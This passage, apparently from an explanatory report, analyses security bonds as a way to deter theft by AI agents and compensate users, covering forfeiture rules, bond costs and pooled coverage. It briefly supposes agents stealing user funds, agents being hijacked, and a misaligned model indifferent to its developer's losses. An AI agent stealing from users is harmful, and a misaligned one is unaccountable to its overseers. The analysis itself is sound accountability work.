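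These amounts would make theft unprofitable, but the user is guaranteed to get the money back only if the rules require the forfeited part of the bond to go to the user and to be at least as large as the exposure. If only a third of a $1,500 bond were forfeited after a $1,500 theft, the studio would still be $1,000 short.

The bond also has to come from someone other than the user. At an interest rate of 5%, a developer would pay $75 a year to keep $1,500 on deposit for the studio, and would probably add this to its price. A $248,000 bond for an L4 agent would cost $12,400 a year. Gatta and colleagues note that larger deposits make both theft and honest work more expensive, and can affect how much effort an honest agent makes.

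A bond directly deters a dishonest developer, who would lose the money. It doesn't deter a thief who takes over someone else's agent, and a misaligned model may not care what its developer loses. In those cases the bond can still compensate the user, and it gives the developer a reason to protect its keys and test its models.

Developers might save money by sharing one pool of bonds, as insurers do. A pool of $66,000 could cover 50 separate losses of $1,320, but if a shared fault affected 1,000 agents at once, the pool would pay each user only $66.
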